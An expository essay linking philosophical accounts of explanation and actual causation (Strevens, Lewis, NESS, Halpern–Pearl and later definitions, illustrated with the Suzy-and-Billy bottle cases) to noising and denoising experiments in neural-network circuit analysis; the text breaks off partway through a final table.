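Michael Strevens starts with everything that influenced an event and discards whatever made no difference to whether it happened. He worked this out at length in *Depth* (2008). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, the procedure goes roughly as follows:

1. Collect true statements about the causes and the relevant laws that together entail that the event occurred. The derivation has to mirror the way the causes produced the event.
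2. Delete every statement that the entailment does not need.
3. Replace the remaining statements with vaguer ones, as long as they still entail the event.

Strevens calls what is left an explanatory kernel, and everything in it made a difference. In an earlier paper, *Mackie Remixed* (Strevens, 2007), he gives the example of someone who breaks a jar with a 2 kg cannonball. The exact weight isn't needed to entail that the jar broke, only that the ball weighed between 1 and 10 kg. The explanation should therefore cite only that the ball was heavy, though not too heavy to throw.

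Leaving aside the vaguer replacements, a kernel $M$ for an event $e$ satisfies two conditions:

$$M \models e, \qquad \text{and for every } s \in M, \quad M \setminus \{s\} \not\models e$$

For Strevens, a model $M$ explains an event if it is minimally sufficient, meaning that $M$ entails the event and contains nothing superfluous. He does not require that the event fail to occur when the things $M$ describes are absent.

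Strevens's removal differs from ablation, however. Strevens points out that removing gravity from the description of the jar means leaving its strength unspecified, not supposing that there is no gravity. By this standard, a sufficient set of components must guarantee the output whatever the omitted components do. Faithfulness requires only that the output survive one particular replacement for each omitted component.

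The two standards can select different parts. Let $Y = A \text{ AND NOT } D$, where $D$ is an inhibitor that is off on the given prompt. If we ablate $D$ by setting it to 0, the circuit containing only $A$ is perfectly faithful. But "$A$ is on" does not entail that the output is on, because $D$ might be on too. A kernel would therefore have to include the fact that $D$ was off, while a circuit drawn in the usual way would omit $D$ as inactive.

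### What happens to redundant parts

Strevens's procedure correctly counts $A$, the main component of the backup network, as part of the explanation, even though ablating it does not change the output. The statements "the input is on", "$A$ copies the input" and "if $A$ is on, the output is on" together entail the output, and the entailment fails if any of them is removed. The kernel omits the backup, and Strevens thinks this is right, since a backup does not make the actual cause any less of a cause.

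But entailment alone would count the backup, $B$, as part of the mechanism. If the input is on, the output must be on whether or not $A$ is, because $B$ takes over when $A$ is off. This derivation uses the rule for $B$ and never states that $A$ was on. To exclude it, we need the requirement that a derivation mirror the actual causal process, in which $B$ did nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that Strevens leaves the notion of mirroring largely to intuition.

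Real backups are also usually active to some degree. Wang and colleagues' backup name movers, for example, contribute a little even in the intact model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* raise a related worry, using the example of two people who throw rocks at a bottle. The rock that arrives too late still has a tiny physical influence on how the bottle shatters, so the procedure might keep that throw and delete the one that broke the bottle.

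Strevens also considers a case with two simultaneous causes, in which two guards throw their swords at an intruder and both hit the heart. An explanation that mentions both throws contains more than it needs, so one must be left out. Removing unnecessary detail from the remaining description leaves a kernel that cites a single throw but fits either one equally well.

For the OR network, where $A$ and $B$ both copy the input, this gives an explanation like "a component copied the 1 to the output". A circuit cannot express this because it is a list of particular components. Anyone reporting a circuit must choose $A$, $B$ or both, and because $A$ and $B$ are symmetric, there is no reason to prefer one to the other.

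The answer may change if the two components work differently. Strevens requires the processes that fit a kernel to be physically similar, a condition he calls cohesion. This rules out explaining a broken window by "a rock or a sonic boom". If $A$ copied the input directly and $B$ reconstructed it in a quite different way, one vague description could not cover both. There would be two kernels, and each component would be explanatory because it belongs to one of them.

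It is hard to know how much similarity is enough. According to the review of *Depth* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Strevens asks for the best combination of generality, cohesion and accuracy without specifying how to measure them or weigh them against each other. Circuit researchers have the same problem when a smaller circuit is slightly less faithful than a larger one.

### Does more detail make a better explanation?

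Many philosophers of mechanism would object to discarding so much. Craver once criticized Hodgkin and Huxley's model of the nerve impulse as only a sketch of a mechanism, because it describes channels in the cell membrane opening and closing but not the molecular machinery that opens and closes them. Critics responded that omitting detail can improve an explanation, or at least not harm it.

In 2020 Craver and David Kaplan replied that they meant relevant detail, and that relevance depends on the contrast being explained, that is, why one thing happened rather than another. This narrows the dispute, because neither side now wants detail for its own sake, but they can still disagree about redundant parts. If relevance is causal betweenness, an explanation of the OR network must include both $A$ and $B$ to be complete, whereas for Strevens including both is a mistake.

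Specifying the contrast helps decide whether $B$ belongs in an explanation of the backup network. $A$ is relevant to why the network outputs 1 rather than 0 on this input, and $B$ is not. But an explanation of why the network still outputs 1 after someone has ablated $A$ has to mention $B$. Researchers who disagree about whether to include backup heads may therefore be answering different questions about the same model.

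### Chains and colliders in a neural network

Causal abstraction brings some of these ideas to neural networks. It compares the network with a much smaller causal model that has only a few variables. Each variable in the small model stands for a group of components, and a translation $\tau$ converts the group's activations into a value of that variable. The small model $\mathcal{H}$ is an abstraction of the network $\mathcal{L}$ if, for every intervention $i$ that the translation covers,

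$$\tau(\mathcal{L} \text{ after } i) = \mathcal{H} \text{ after } \tau(i)$$

Changing the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the change and making it in the small model.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses this as a common language for interpretability methods. Testing only a model's outputs corresponds to a chain of two variables, input → output. Causal mediation corresponds to a chain with a third variable between the input and the output. Mediation is close to causal betweenness, which Craver and colleagues describe as a kind of mediation. Ablation, including circuit analysis, corresponds to a three-variable collider, in which two variables each have an arrow into a third.

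A collider can represent a circuit test, with the prompt as one cause, a switch that ablates some set of components as the other, and the model's output as the effect. If the switch ablates everything outside the circuit, the circuit is sufficient when the behavior is the same in both positions. If the switch ablates the circuit, the circuit is necessary as a set when ablation makes the behavior disappear. The collider can therefore represent either criterion, and it does not require the circuit to be minimal.

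Unlike a circuit, the three-variable chain can group components into a single variable. In the OR network, $A$ and $B$ can be replaced by a variable $M$ that is 1 if at least one of them is on, which makes the small model $X \to M \to Y$. Ablating $A$ alone leaves $M$ at 1 and the output on, while ablating both sets $M$ to 0 and turns the output off, as the small model predicts. $M$ is sufficient for the output, necessary for it and not superfluous, so the criteria no longer conflict. The explanation is nearly the one that Strevens's procedure gave, that some component copied the 1. The same grouping is possible in the backup network. However, $M$ does not distinguish a component that produced the output from one that was only available as a backup.

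Grouping can also go too far. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a circuit purely by sufficiency, as a part of the model's computational graph that can fully recreate the model's input-output behavior without the rest. It points out that every network has such a circuit with any number of components, because one variable can carry out the entire computation while all the others stay constant.

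## When is something a cause although removing it changes nothing?

Strevens's procedure requires a derivation that mirrors the actual causal process, so it assumes we can tell which events were causes. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have looked for a general rule for identifying them, a problem known as actual causation. Actual causation concerns particular events, such as whether this throw broke this bottle, rather than generalizations such as "rocks break glass".

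Under the law's usual rule, the but-for test, an event $c$ caused an event $e$ if both happened and $e$ would not have happened but for $c$. The test works in most everyday cases, but it fails when something else was also bringing about $e$, or would have done so if $c$ had not happened.

### Two throwers and one bottle

In the standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, have rocks and perfect aim. Suzy throws at a bottle, and the bottle shatters. What Billy does differs between versions of the example. The variables $ST$ and $BT$ stand for Suzy's and Billy's throws, $SH$ and $BH$ for their rocks hitting the intact bottle, and $BS$ for the bottle shattering. Each variable is 1 if its event happens and 0 otherwise.

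| Case | What happens | Equations |
|---|---|---|
| Overdetermination | Both throw, and the rocks hit together | $BS = ST \text{ OR } BT$ |
| Early preemption | Billy would throw only if Suzy did not, so he keeps his rock | $SH = ST$, $BT = \text{NOT } ST$, $BS = SH \text{ OR } BT$ |
| Late preemption | Both throw, but Suzy's rock arrives first | $SH = ST$, $BH = BT \text{ AND NOT } SH$, $BS = SH \text{ OR } BH$ |

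These are structural equations, meaning the right-hand side determines the left-hand side and not the reverse. To find out what would have happened if Suzy had not thrown, we set $ST$ to 0 and recompute everything downstream.

If Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle still shatters in all three cases. Under overdetermination, Billy's rock hits it as before. In early preemption, Billy now throws ($BT$ switches to 1), and in late preemption, his rock now hits the bottle ($BH$ switches to 1). Suzy's throw therefore fails the but-for test in each case. This is clearly wrong for preemption, since her rock broke the bottle and his did not. Under overdetermination, Billy's throw fails too, so the test implies that neither throw caused the bottle to shatter.

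### Lewis's chains

Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, held that passing the but-for test is sufficient but not necessary for being a cause. On his theory, $c$ causes $e$ if a chain of events leads from $c$ to $e$ and each event depends on the one before it.

Early preemption has such a chain, in which the hit depends on Suzy's throw and the shattering depends on the hit. To check the second link, suppose Suzy's rock had vanished in mid-air. Because she had thrown it, Billy would still not have thrown his, and the bottle would have survived. In the equations, setting $SH$ to 0 while $ST$ stays at 1 leaves $BT$ at 0, so $BS$ becomes 0. This argument requires that we not infer from the missing rock that Suzy never threw. *How Effects Depend on Their Causes* gives an everyday version, in which you press the elevator button and I would have pressed it if I hadn't seen you do so.

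Late preemption has no such chain, because if Suzy's rock had vanished at any point in its flight, Billy's would have hit the intact bottle a moment later. Chains do not help with overdetermination either, because no intermediate event on Suzy's side is necessary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about preemption led Lewis to revise the theory fairly radically.

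### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

Another approach starts from sufficiency. In 1965 the philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed that a cause is typically an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. For example, a short circuit doesn't burn a house down by itself, but it does when there is flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. Those other conditions would not have been enough without the short circuit. The combination isn't necessary, because houses can catch fire in other ways.

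Suzy's throw, like the bottle's fragility, is an INUS condition of the shattering. But for a claim about one particular event, Mackie also required that no separate sufficient condition was present. Under overdetermination, each throw is part of a separate sufficient condition, so neither qualifies as a cause. In late preemption, whether Suzy's throw qualifies depends on how we describe the sufficient condition that includes Billy's throw. If that condition requires that no other rock hits the bottle first, it was not met, and Suzy's throw is a cause. If it requires only an accurate throw, it was met, and Suzy's throw does not qualify.

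The legal scholar Richard Wright dropped the requirement that rival conditions be absent. Under his NESS test, a cause is a *necessary element of a sufficient set* of conditions that actually held. Each throw then counts as a cause under overdetermination, because $\{ST = 1\}$ is sufficient for the shattering and the empty set is not.

Lewis had already objected that analyses of this kind have trouble excluding preempted causes. In the late preemption example, Billy also threw accurately, and an accurate throw guarantees a broken bottle. So his throw seems to be a necessary element of a sufficient set, even though his rock hit nothing.

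Wright answered that the set must satisfy the conditions of a causal law that was actually at work, not merely let us infer the effect. Beckers (2020) formalizes this with structural equations in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*. A set of facts is sufficient for a value of $E$ if the equation for $E$ gives that value whatever values the other variables take. $C$ is a direct NESS cause if it belongs to such a set of actual facts and the set is no longer sufficient without it. $C$ is a NESS cause if a chain of direct NESS causes connects it to the effect.

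In late preemption, Suzy's throw ($ST = 1$) is a direct cause of $SH = 1$, which is a direct cause of $BS = 1$. Billy's throw ($BT = 1$) could act only through $BH$, but $BH$ is 0, which contributes nothing to the shattering. So Suzy's throw is a cause and Billy's is not. Beckers's *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) distinguishes the grades of sufficiency involved. If we set $BT$ to 1 and leave everything else alone, the bottle always shatters, but $BT = 1$ does not guarantee shattering if we may also set $SH$ and $BH$ to 0.

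NESS counts too many things as causes. Suppose Suzy stays at home and Billy's rock breaks the bottle. Her not throwing is a necessary element of the conditions under which his rock hits, and his hit breaks the bottle. By the chain rule, her not throwing therefore caused the shattering. Beckers calls this result unacceptable.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl kept the but-for test but allowed some circumstances to stay fixed while applying it. They published versions in 2001 and 2005. Halpern simplified the definition in 2015 and presented the modified form at length in his 2016 book *Actual Causality*. Let $X$ be one variable or several, with actual values $x$, and let $\varphi$ be the effect. Then $X = x$ is an actual cause of $\varphi$ if three conditions hold:

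1. $X = x$ and $\varphi$ both actually happened.
2. There are other variables $W$, with actual values $w$, and an alternative setting $x'$, such that $\varphi$ does not happen when we set $X$ to $x'$ and hold $W$ at $w$:

$$[X \leftarrow x',\; W \leftarrow w]\; \neg\varphi$$

3. $X$ is minimal, so no smaller part of it satisfies the first two conditions.

Without the third condition, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a forest fire. A witness consists of the variables held fixed, their values, and the alternative setting of the cause. It shows that the outcome depends on the cause, a dependence that the backup had hidden.

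In late preemption, the witness is $BH$, which we hold at 0 because Billy's rock did not hit the intact bottle. If Suzy does not throw, $SH$ is also 0 and the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because when $BT$ is 0 the bottle still shatters, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values. In early preemption, we hold $BT$ at 0 because Billy did not throw, and the shattering again depends on Suzy.

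The imagined situation in late preemption is odd because Billy throws accurately at an intact bottle, yet his rock does not hit it. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) concedes that holding variables fixed seems somewhat ad hoc at first, but defends it as a way to follow the influence along one path while blocking the others.

Under overdetermination, holding variables at their actual values does not show that either throw alone is a cause. With $BT$ held at 1, the bottle shatters whatever Suzy does. The bottle survives only if both throws are changed, so the pair $\{ST = 1, BT = 1\}$ is the cause and each throw is only part of it. If it had taken two rocks to break the bottle, each throw would have been a cause by itself. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, considers it an advantage that the definition distinguishes these situations.

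### What the earlier versions allowed

In the 2001 and 2005 versions, a witness could be set to values it did not actually have. If we suppose that Billy did not throw, the shattering depends on Suzy's throw, and the same holds for Billy's throw with the roles reversed. Each throw is therefore a full cause, even though either alone would have been enough.

This freedom needs a restriction. Without one, we could suppose that Suzy does not throw in the late preemption case, and Billy's throw would count as a cause. Halpern and Pearl therefore required that the effect still occur, with the candidate cause in place, when we return any of the remaining variables to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this requirement because the bottle survives if Suzy does not throw, Billy does, and we set $BH$ back to its actual value of 0.

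The 2001 restriction was too weak. Suppose a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C shoots. A loads the gun, B does not shoot, and C does. The 2001 restriction still lets A's loading count as a cause of the death, because if B had shot and C had not, the prisoner's death would have depended on whether A loaded the gun. The 2005 version also requires the effect to occur when only some of the imagined changes are made. If we change only C's action, neither B nor C shoots and the prisoner lives, so A's loading no longer counts as a cause.

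Even the 2005 version gives strange results in elections. Suppose 17 people vote for one candidate, 2 for another, and none for a third. The 2 losing voters then count as causes of the winner's victory, because if 8 of the winner's supporters had voted for the third candidate, a losing voter who joined them would have created a tie. Under the modified definition, the losing voters are not part of any cause. The causes are the groups of 8 among the winner's 17 voters, because 8 is the smallest number whose defection to the runner-up would change the result.

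Halpern proves that every part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both earlier definitions. The modified definition is also easier to check computationally.

### How far apart are NESS and Halpern–Pearl?

In cases of overdetermination, the two definitions differ largely in labels, since an event that counts as a cause under NESS is part of a cause under the modified definition. *AUDITA* (2026), a paper on assigning responsibility for accidents, proves that this holds in every monotone model, where no event works against the outcome. In such a model, the causes under the modified definition are the minimal sets that contain at least one member of every minimal sufficient set. Suzy's throw and Billy's throw are each a minimal sufficient set for the bottle breaking, so a cause under the modified definition has to include both.

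The core of the proof is that if an event belongs to a minimal cause, some minimal sufficient set must contain that event and no other member of the cause. Otherwise, we could drop the event from the cause. The event is necessary for the sufficiency of that set, which makes it a NESS cause. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already shown that a NESS-style definition agrees with the 2005 version under conditions that all of Halpern and Pearl's examples meet. The equations for preemption are not monotone, because Suzy's throw or hit prevents one of Billy's.

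Both approaches have difficulty with unequal contributions. In an example from *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017), Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. Under NESS, Jane did not contribute to the death, because Julie's dose is sufficient alone and any sufficient set must include it. The answer would be the same if Jane had given 99% of a lethal dose.

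The modified definition gives the same result if Julie could have given nothing. But if her only alternative was half a dose, neither woman could have saved Bob alone, and Jane becomes part of the cause. It is hard to see why Jane's status should depend on options Julie did not take. Dyrkolbotn prefers to treat causes as contributions, so Jane counts as a cause either way.

Whether a throw counts as a cause also depends on which variables we include. Halpern shows this for a fire that has two sufficient causes, lightning and a dropped match, and the same changes to the model work for the bottle. If we add variables for "only Suzy's rock hit", "only Billy's rock hit" and "both hit", we can hold the first two at 0, and each throw becomes a full cause. If we add only the variable for Billy's rock hitting alone, Suzy's throw is the sole cause and Billy's is not part of any cause. Halpern defends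 this on the grounds that the variables express what we care about, although the two throws are exactly the same in all of these models.

### Dependence and production

The disagreements may arise because "cause" has two meanings, which Hall calls dependence and production in *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004). An effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. A cause produces an effect if it helps bring the effect about, as Suzy's rock does when it strikes the glass.

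Late preemption is a case of production without dependence. For a case of dependence without production, suppose a guard is about to catch Suzy's rock and Billy trips him. The shattering depends on the trip, but nothing passes from the tripped guard to the bottle. Hall calls this double prevention, since Billy prevents something that would have prevented the shattering. He applies the distinction to an older puzzle in which heavy rain in April saves a forest from burning in May, and lightning sets it alight in June. The June fire depends on the rain, because otherwise there would have been no forest left to burn, but the rain did not produce the fire.

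Hall argues that production is transitive, local and intrinsic. Transitivity means that if A produces B and B produces C, then A produces C. Locality means that a continuous sequence of events connects cause and effect. Intrinsicness means that whether a process is causal depends on the process itself and the laws of nature, not on what else happens nearby. This last feature explains why Suzy's throw is still a cause in late preemption, when Billy is present. Her throw would have been a cause without him, and the process from her hand to the bottle is the same with him there. Dependence need not have any of these features, but unlike production it applies to omissions, such as a gardener's failure to water a plant. Hall is much more confident of the distinction than of his own analysis of production, which he calls speculative.

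A boulder shows why dependence is not transitive. It rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. Let $B$ be the boulder, $D$ the ducking and $S$ the survival:

$$D = B, \qquad S = (\text{NOT } B) \text{ OR } D$$

The hiker would not have ducked if the boulder had not rolled, and once it was rolling, the hiker would not have survived without ducking. But the hiker's survival does not depend on the boulder, since the hiker would have been safe if it had never rolled.

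Lewis knew that dependence might not be transitive, but he insisted that causation is, so he defined causation by chains of dependence. His theory therefore makes the boulder a cause of the hiker's survival, as does NESS. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, the boulder is not a cause, because the hiker survives without it no matter which variables are held fixed. The example need not count against Hall's view, because he claims transitivity only for production, whereas ducking prevents a death and prevention is a matter of dependence.

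### The engineer's switch

In another of Hall's examples, an engineer flips a railway switch and sends a train along the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives exactly as it would have done otherwise. Most philosophers deny that flipping the switch caused the arrival. With $F$ for the flip, $RT$ and $LT$ for the train taking the right or left track, and $A$ for the arrival, we have:

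$$RT = F, \qquad LT = \text{NOT } F, \qquad A = RT \text{ OR } LT$$

These are the equations for early preemption, with the flip in place of Suzy's throw and the left-hand track in place of Billy. Any definition based only on the equations and the actual values must therefore classify the flip and the throw the same way, although most people count Suzy's throw as a cause but not the flip.

Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, both the flip and Suzy's throw are causes. For the flip, we hold $LT$ at 0, and without the flip the train then takes neither track. Halpern responds by ranking situations by how normal they are. He excludes this witness because a train that vanishes when the switch points left is less normal than what actually happened. In the corresponding witness for Suzy, Billy means to throw his rock but keeps it, which is less strange because people do change their minds.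 The ranking therefore separates the two cases using our expectations about trains and children rather than the causal structure.

### Combining sufficiency with a difference

Several newer definitions try to avoid such rankings. Sander Beckers and Joost Vennekens begin with NESS and add that the alternative to the cause must not also be a NESS cause of the effect. This handles the switch case, where flipping the switch doesn't count as a cause because leaving it alone would also have produced the arrival, by the left-hand track. But Suzy's not throwing would likewise have produced the shattering, through Billy, so the definition wrongly rejects her throw as a cause in both kinds of preemption.

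Beckers fixes this in the Counterfactual NESS (CNESS) definition by comparing paths. A cause must produce the effect along some path, and its alternative must not produce the effect along that path or any part of it. Suzy's throw produces the effect through her own rock, while her not throwing would have produced it through Billy's, so her throw is a cause again. Flipping the switch is also a cause, because the two tracks are different paths. The boulder is not a cause, because without it the hiker survives by a direct path, which counts as part of the longer path taken when the boulder falls.

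*Actual Causation* (Andreas and Günther, 2022) tests a possible cause by removing information from the model, rather than by supposing that the cause didn't happen. We remove information until the model no longer settles whether the effect happens, and then add the possible cause. It is a cause if the effect now follows, and still follows when we set any other variables to their actual values. In the overdetermination case, we remove the information about both throws and add Suzy's, and the shattering follows. Billy's throw passes the same test. In the switch case, the equations alone guarantee that the train arrives, so removing information can't leave the arrival unsettled, and the flip cannot be a cause.

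The definition in Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, separates producing an outcome from merely rerouting it. It has three main requirements:

- The effect must change when we change the cause, if necessary after setting some other variables to any values we like. But we may set only variables that changing the cause would not itself affect, and every change must be needed.
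- Either the cause acts directly on the effect, or there is a path between them on which each intermediate event changes and is itself a cause of the effect.
- The alternative to the cause must not meet these same requirements.

In the switch example, changing the flip affects both tracks, so we may not set any other variable, and the train still arrives. In late preemption, we may set $BT$ to 0 because Billy throws regardless of what Suzy does. The shattering then depends on Suzy's throw, and her rock's hit is itself a cause, as required. Billy's throw fails the test. To make the shattering depend on his throw, we have to stop Suzy's rock, and when we then cancel his throw, the only intermediate event on his path, $BH$, is 0, just as it actually was.

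The table applies each definition to the equations above. For Andreas and Günther it uses the preliminary version of their definition.

| Definition | Overdetermination: each throw | Early preemption: Suzy's throw | Late preemption: Suzy's throw | Switch: the flip | Survival: the boulder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | No | No | No | No | No |
| Lewis's chains | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
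| NESS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Modified Halpern–Pearl | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Beckers and Vennekens | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| CNESS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Andreas and Günther | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Lee and Bareinboim | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

Lee and Bareinboim describe their definition as the first to classify all the canonical cases correctly, but they include only late preemption among those cases. They accept that their definition treats early preemption the same way as the switch, and argue that any definition that doesn't count switches as causes must also exclude early preemption, unless the model contains more detail.

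### Can a richer model separate Suzy from the switch?

We can add detail with a variable $R$ for Billy's readiness to throw, so that $BT = R \text{ AND NOT } ST$. The equations no longer guarantee a broken bottle, since Billy might not have been ready. Andreas and Günther can now leave the shattering open, and Suzy's throw becomes a cause. But we can also add a variable to the railway example for whether the left-hand track is clear. The two examples' equations then match again, and the flip becomes a cause too on the preliminary definition.

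Andreas and Günther have since proposed definitions that depend on whether the facts we forget are deviant, for instance because they violate a moral norm. Beckers (2026) objects in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, using two stories with the same structure. In one, a trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands by to shoot if the trainee loses her nerve. In the other, a trainee surgeon saves a patient while a supervisor stands by to operate. Only the supervising assassin's intention violates a norm, so under the later definitions the trainee assassin caused the death but the trainee surgeon did not cause the recovery.

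Beckers also questions whether the rival approaches differ as much as their names suggest. Andreas and Günther divide their seven definitions into three competing types. Some require that the effect follows once we add the cause, others that it fails without the cause, and others that the cause belongs to a minimal sufficient set. Beckers proves that their latest definition can take all three forms. The proof relies on the fact that if the effect follows both from the cause's presence and from its absence, it follows from the rest of the model alone. So when the effect follows from the cause's presence, the rest of the model leaves the effect open exactly when the cause's absence does not guarantee it.

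The definitions are supported mainly by their agreement with intuitions about examples, and Beckers argues that these intuitions are weak evidence because their own defenders keep revising them. Kistler (2025) surveys the wider field in *Metaphysics of Causation* and concludes that no existing account fully reduces causation to something else, though some distinguish several useful concepts of cause.

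Lee and Bareinboim suggest describing the outcome more finely instead. If the effect is that Suzy's rock shattered the bottle, rather than just that the bottle shattered, her throw passes even the but-for test, because without it Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle. But if outcomes are described this finely, flipping the switch is also a but-for cause of the train arriving by the right-hand track.

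## Which experiments test necessity, and which test sufficiency?

Heimersheim and Nanda hold that noising a component in the clean run shows which activations are necessary to maintain a behavior, and that denoising a component in the corrupted run shows which are sufficient to restore it. In both experiments, researchers can observe what happens when a component is changed, whereas philosophers deciding whether Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter have to imagine what would have happened without it.

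*reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, also labels noising "necessity" and denoising "sufficiency", and uses noising by default. Both labels need qualifying, because each experiment tests a component with the rest of the network in only one state. Noising tests it while the rest processes the clean prompt, and denoising tests it while the rest processes the corrupted prompt.

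### AND gates and OR gates

Suppose components $A$ and $B$ both output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, and a third component $C$ combines them. Heimersheim and Nanda compare two ways of combining them:

| $C$ | Clean run | Noise $A$ | Corrupted run | Denoise $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A \text{ AND } B$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $A \text{ OR } B$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Noising $A$ switches the AND gate off, because the gate needs both inputs. Denoising $A$ leaves it off, because $B$ is still 0. The OR gate stays on when we noise $A$, because $B$ is still 1, and switches on when we denoise $A$, because it needs only one input. The results for $B$ are the same, while $C$ passes both tests with either gate.

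Patching one component at a time therefore finds every component of an AND circuit when noising, but only $C$ when denoising. For an OR circuit, the results are reversed. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that in real transformers, AND gates correspond to serial dependence, such as a later head that relies on an earlier one, and OR gates to parallel components, such as backup heads.

### Completing "Nobel Peace"

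Their longer example is an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in layer 0 copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in layer 1 responds to the mixture of the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words.

Noising the encoding of either word destroys the answer, and so does noising the head or the neuron, so all of them count as necessary. If we denoise them one at a time, only the neuron restores the answer. Restoring the head brings back "Nobel", but the neuron still receives a random word where "Peace" should be. Denoising the neuron is enough because its clean value already reflects everything the earlier components contributed. A successful denoising experiment on a late component therefore doesn't show that the earlier ones were unimportant.

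The result also depends on how we corrupt the prompt. If we change only "Nobel" and leave "Peace" in place, restoring the head is enough to bring back "Prize". Heimersheim and Nanda recommend such narrow changes when exploring, because they make denoising more sensitive and noising less so.

Path patching gives similar results. Restoring two connections, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron, recovers the answer, because the head then recomputes its output and passes it to the neuron. But if we noise as many connections as we can without losing the answer, we have to spare those two and the connection from the head to the neuron. Heimersheim and Nanda say that denoising finds a cross-section of the circuit, whereas this kind of noising has to leave the full circuit intact.

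The faithfulness score measures sufficiency, but it does so by noising, overwriting everything outside the circuit. The neuron alone restores the answer under denoising, yet a circuit containing only the neuron would have no faithfulness, because the neuron would receive corrupted inputs. "Sufficient" can mean that a component's clean value is enough to restore the answer, or that a set of components can compute the answer from the prompt. A circuit is supposed to be sufficient in the second sense, which denoising a single component cannot establish.

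### The smallest circuit for each criterion

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* adds a third gate, the ADDER, which sums its inputs. Each input then makes the same difference whatever the others do, so noising and denoising both detect it. The paper combines the three gates in a small network:

$$B_1 = A_1 \text{ AND } A_2, \qquad B_2 = A_3 \text{ OR } A_4, \qquad \text{output} = B_1 + B_2$$

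With everything on, the output is 2. If the candidates for the circuit are the four inputs, the best small circuits are these:

| Inputs in the circuit | Output with the circuit alone | Output with the circuit removed |
|---|---|---|
| $A_1, A_2, A_3$ | 2 | 1 |
| $A_1, A_3, A_4$ | 1 | 0 |
| All four | 2 | 0 |

The smallest perfectly faithful circuit needs both inputs to the AND gate but only one input to the OR gate, and the reverse is true of the smallest circuit whose removal ends the behavior. The paper proves this for the connections, or edges, into each kind of gate, and both circuits must keep every input to an ADDER. A circuit that meets both criteria must keep all four inputs to the AND and OR gates, one more than either criterion requires alone.

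The proof treats each gate as if it fed directly into the output. In a network with several layers, a smaller set may be enough. Here, cutting the two edges from $B_1$ and $B_2$ to the output would stop the behavior. The paper also states that any circuit is a combination of these three gates, but the gates leave out inhibition, so they cannot represent a backup that activates only when the main component is off, or a head that suppresses the right answer.

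Since noising misses OR gates and denoising misses AND gates, the paper proposes combining the two searches. It labels an edge AND if only the noising search finds it, OR if only the denoising search does, and ADDER if both do. The paper tested this on GPT-2 small with three tasks: the sentences about Mary and John, choosing a plausible end year for a war, and choosing between pronouns such as "themselves" and "herself". For each task, it adapted three existing search algorithms and compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 edges.

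Removing the combined circuits damaged the model more than removing circuits found by noising alone, as the theory predicts. The combined circuits also varied less across 30 searches with different random seeds. For the algorithm with the most variable results, at 5,000 edges on the Mary and John task, pairs of combined circuits differed on about 510 fewer edges on average.

The combined circuits were about as faithful as those from noising alone, and those from denoising alone were less faithful. The paper acknowledges that this makes it hard to demonstrate an advantage over existing circuits and describes its contribution as mainly theoretical. But its own theorem predicts this result, because the extra edges are mostly spare inputs to OR gates, which aren't needed for faithfulness. Researchers who score circuits only by faithfulness therefore have no reason to look for these edges.

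The evidence for the gate labels is mixed. In the paper's experiments, removing single edges labeled OR barely changed the output, but this was almost guaranteed, since the label means that noising had missed them. Removing two edges into the same component is more informative. For AND gates, the second removal added little damage, while for ADDER gates it added a lot, as expected. In the circuit for the Mary and John task, OR gates almost always took input from heads with the same function, and AND gates typically combined heads with different functions.

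However, the proportions of the three gates depended on the search algorithm. One algorithm found roughly equal numbers of each, and another found far more ADDER edges. Some ADDER edges get the wrong label if one direction of the search returns more edges than the other, so the paper made both return the same number. The labels therefore partly depend on where a researcher sets the cutoff.

### How the two effects are related

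Real components rarely behave like perfect gates. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) derives an equation that relates the two directions for any component and any score. The equation uses four runs of the model. In $Y_{10}$, for example, the 1 means the rest of the model processes the clean prompt, and the 0 means the component has its corrupted value.

| | Component clean | Component corrupted |
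|---|---|---|
| Rest of the model clean | $Y_{11}$, the clean run | $Y_{10}$, the noised run |
| Rest of the model corrupted | $Y_{01}$, the denoised run | $Y_{00}$, the corrupted run |

The noising effect $N$, the denoising effect $D$ and the interaction $I$ are then:

$$N = Y_{11} - Y_{10}, \qquad D = Y_{01} - Y_{00}, \qquad I = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}$$

Adding $D$ and $I$ cancels $Y_{01}$ and $Y_{00}$, which leaves

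$$N = D + I$$

The interaction measures how much the component's effect changes when the rest of the model switches from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. For one input of each gate, the values are:

| Gate | $N$ | $D$ | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 1 |
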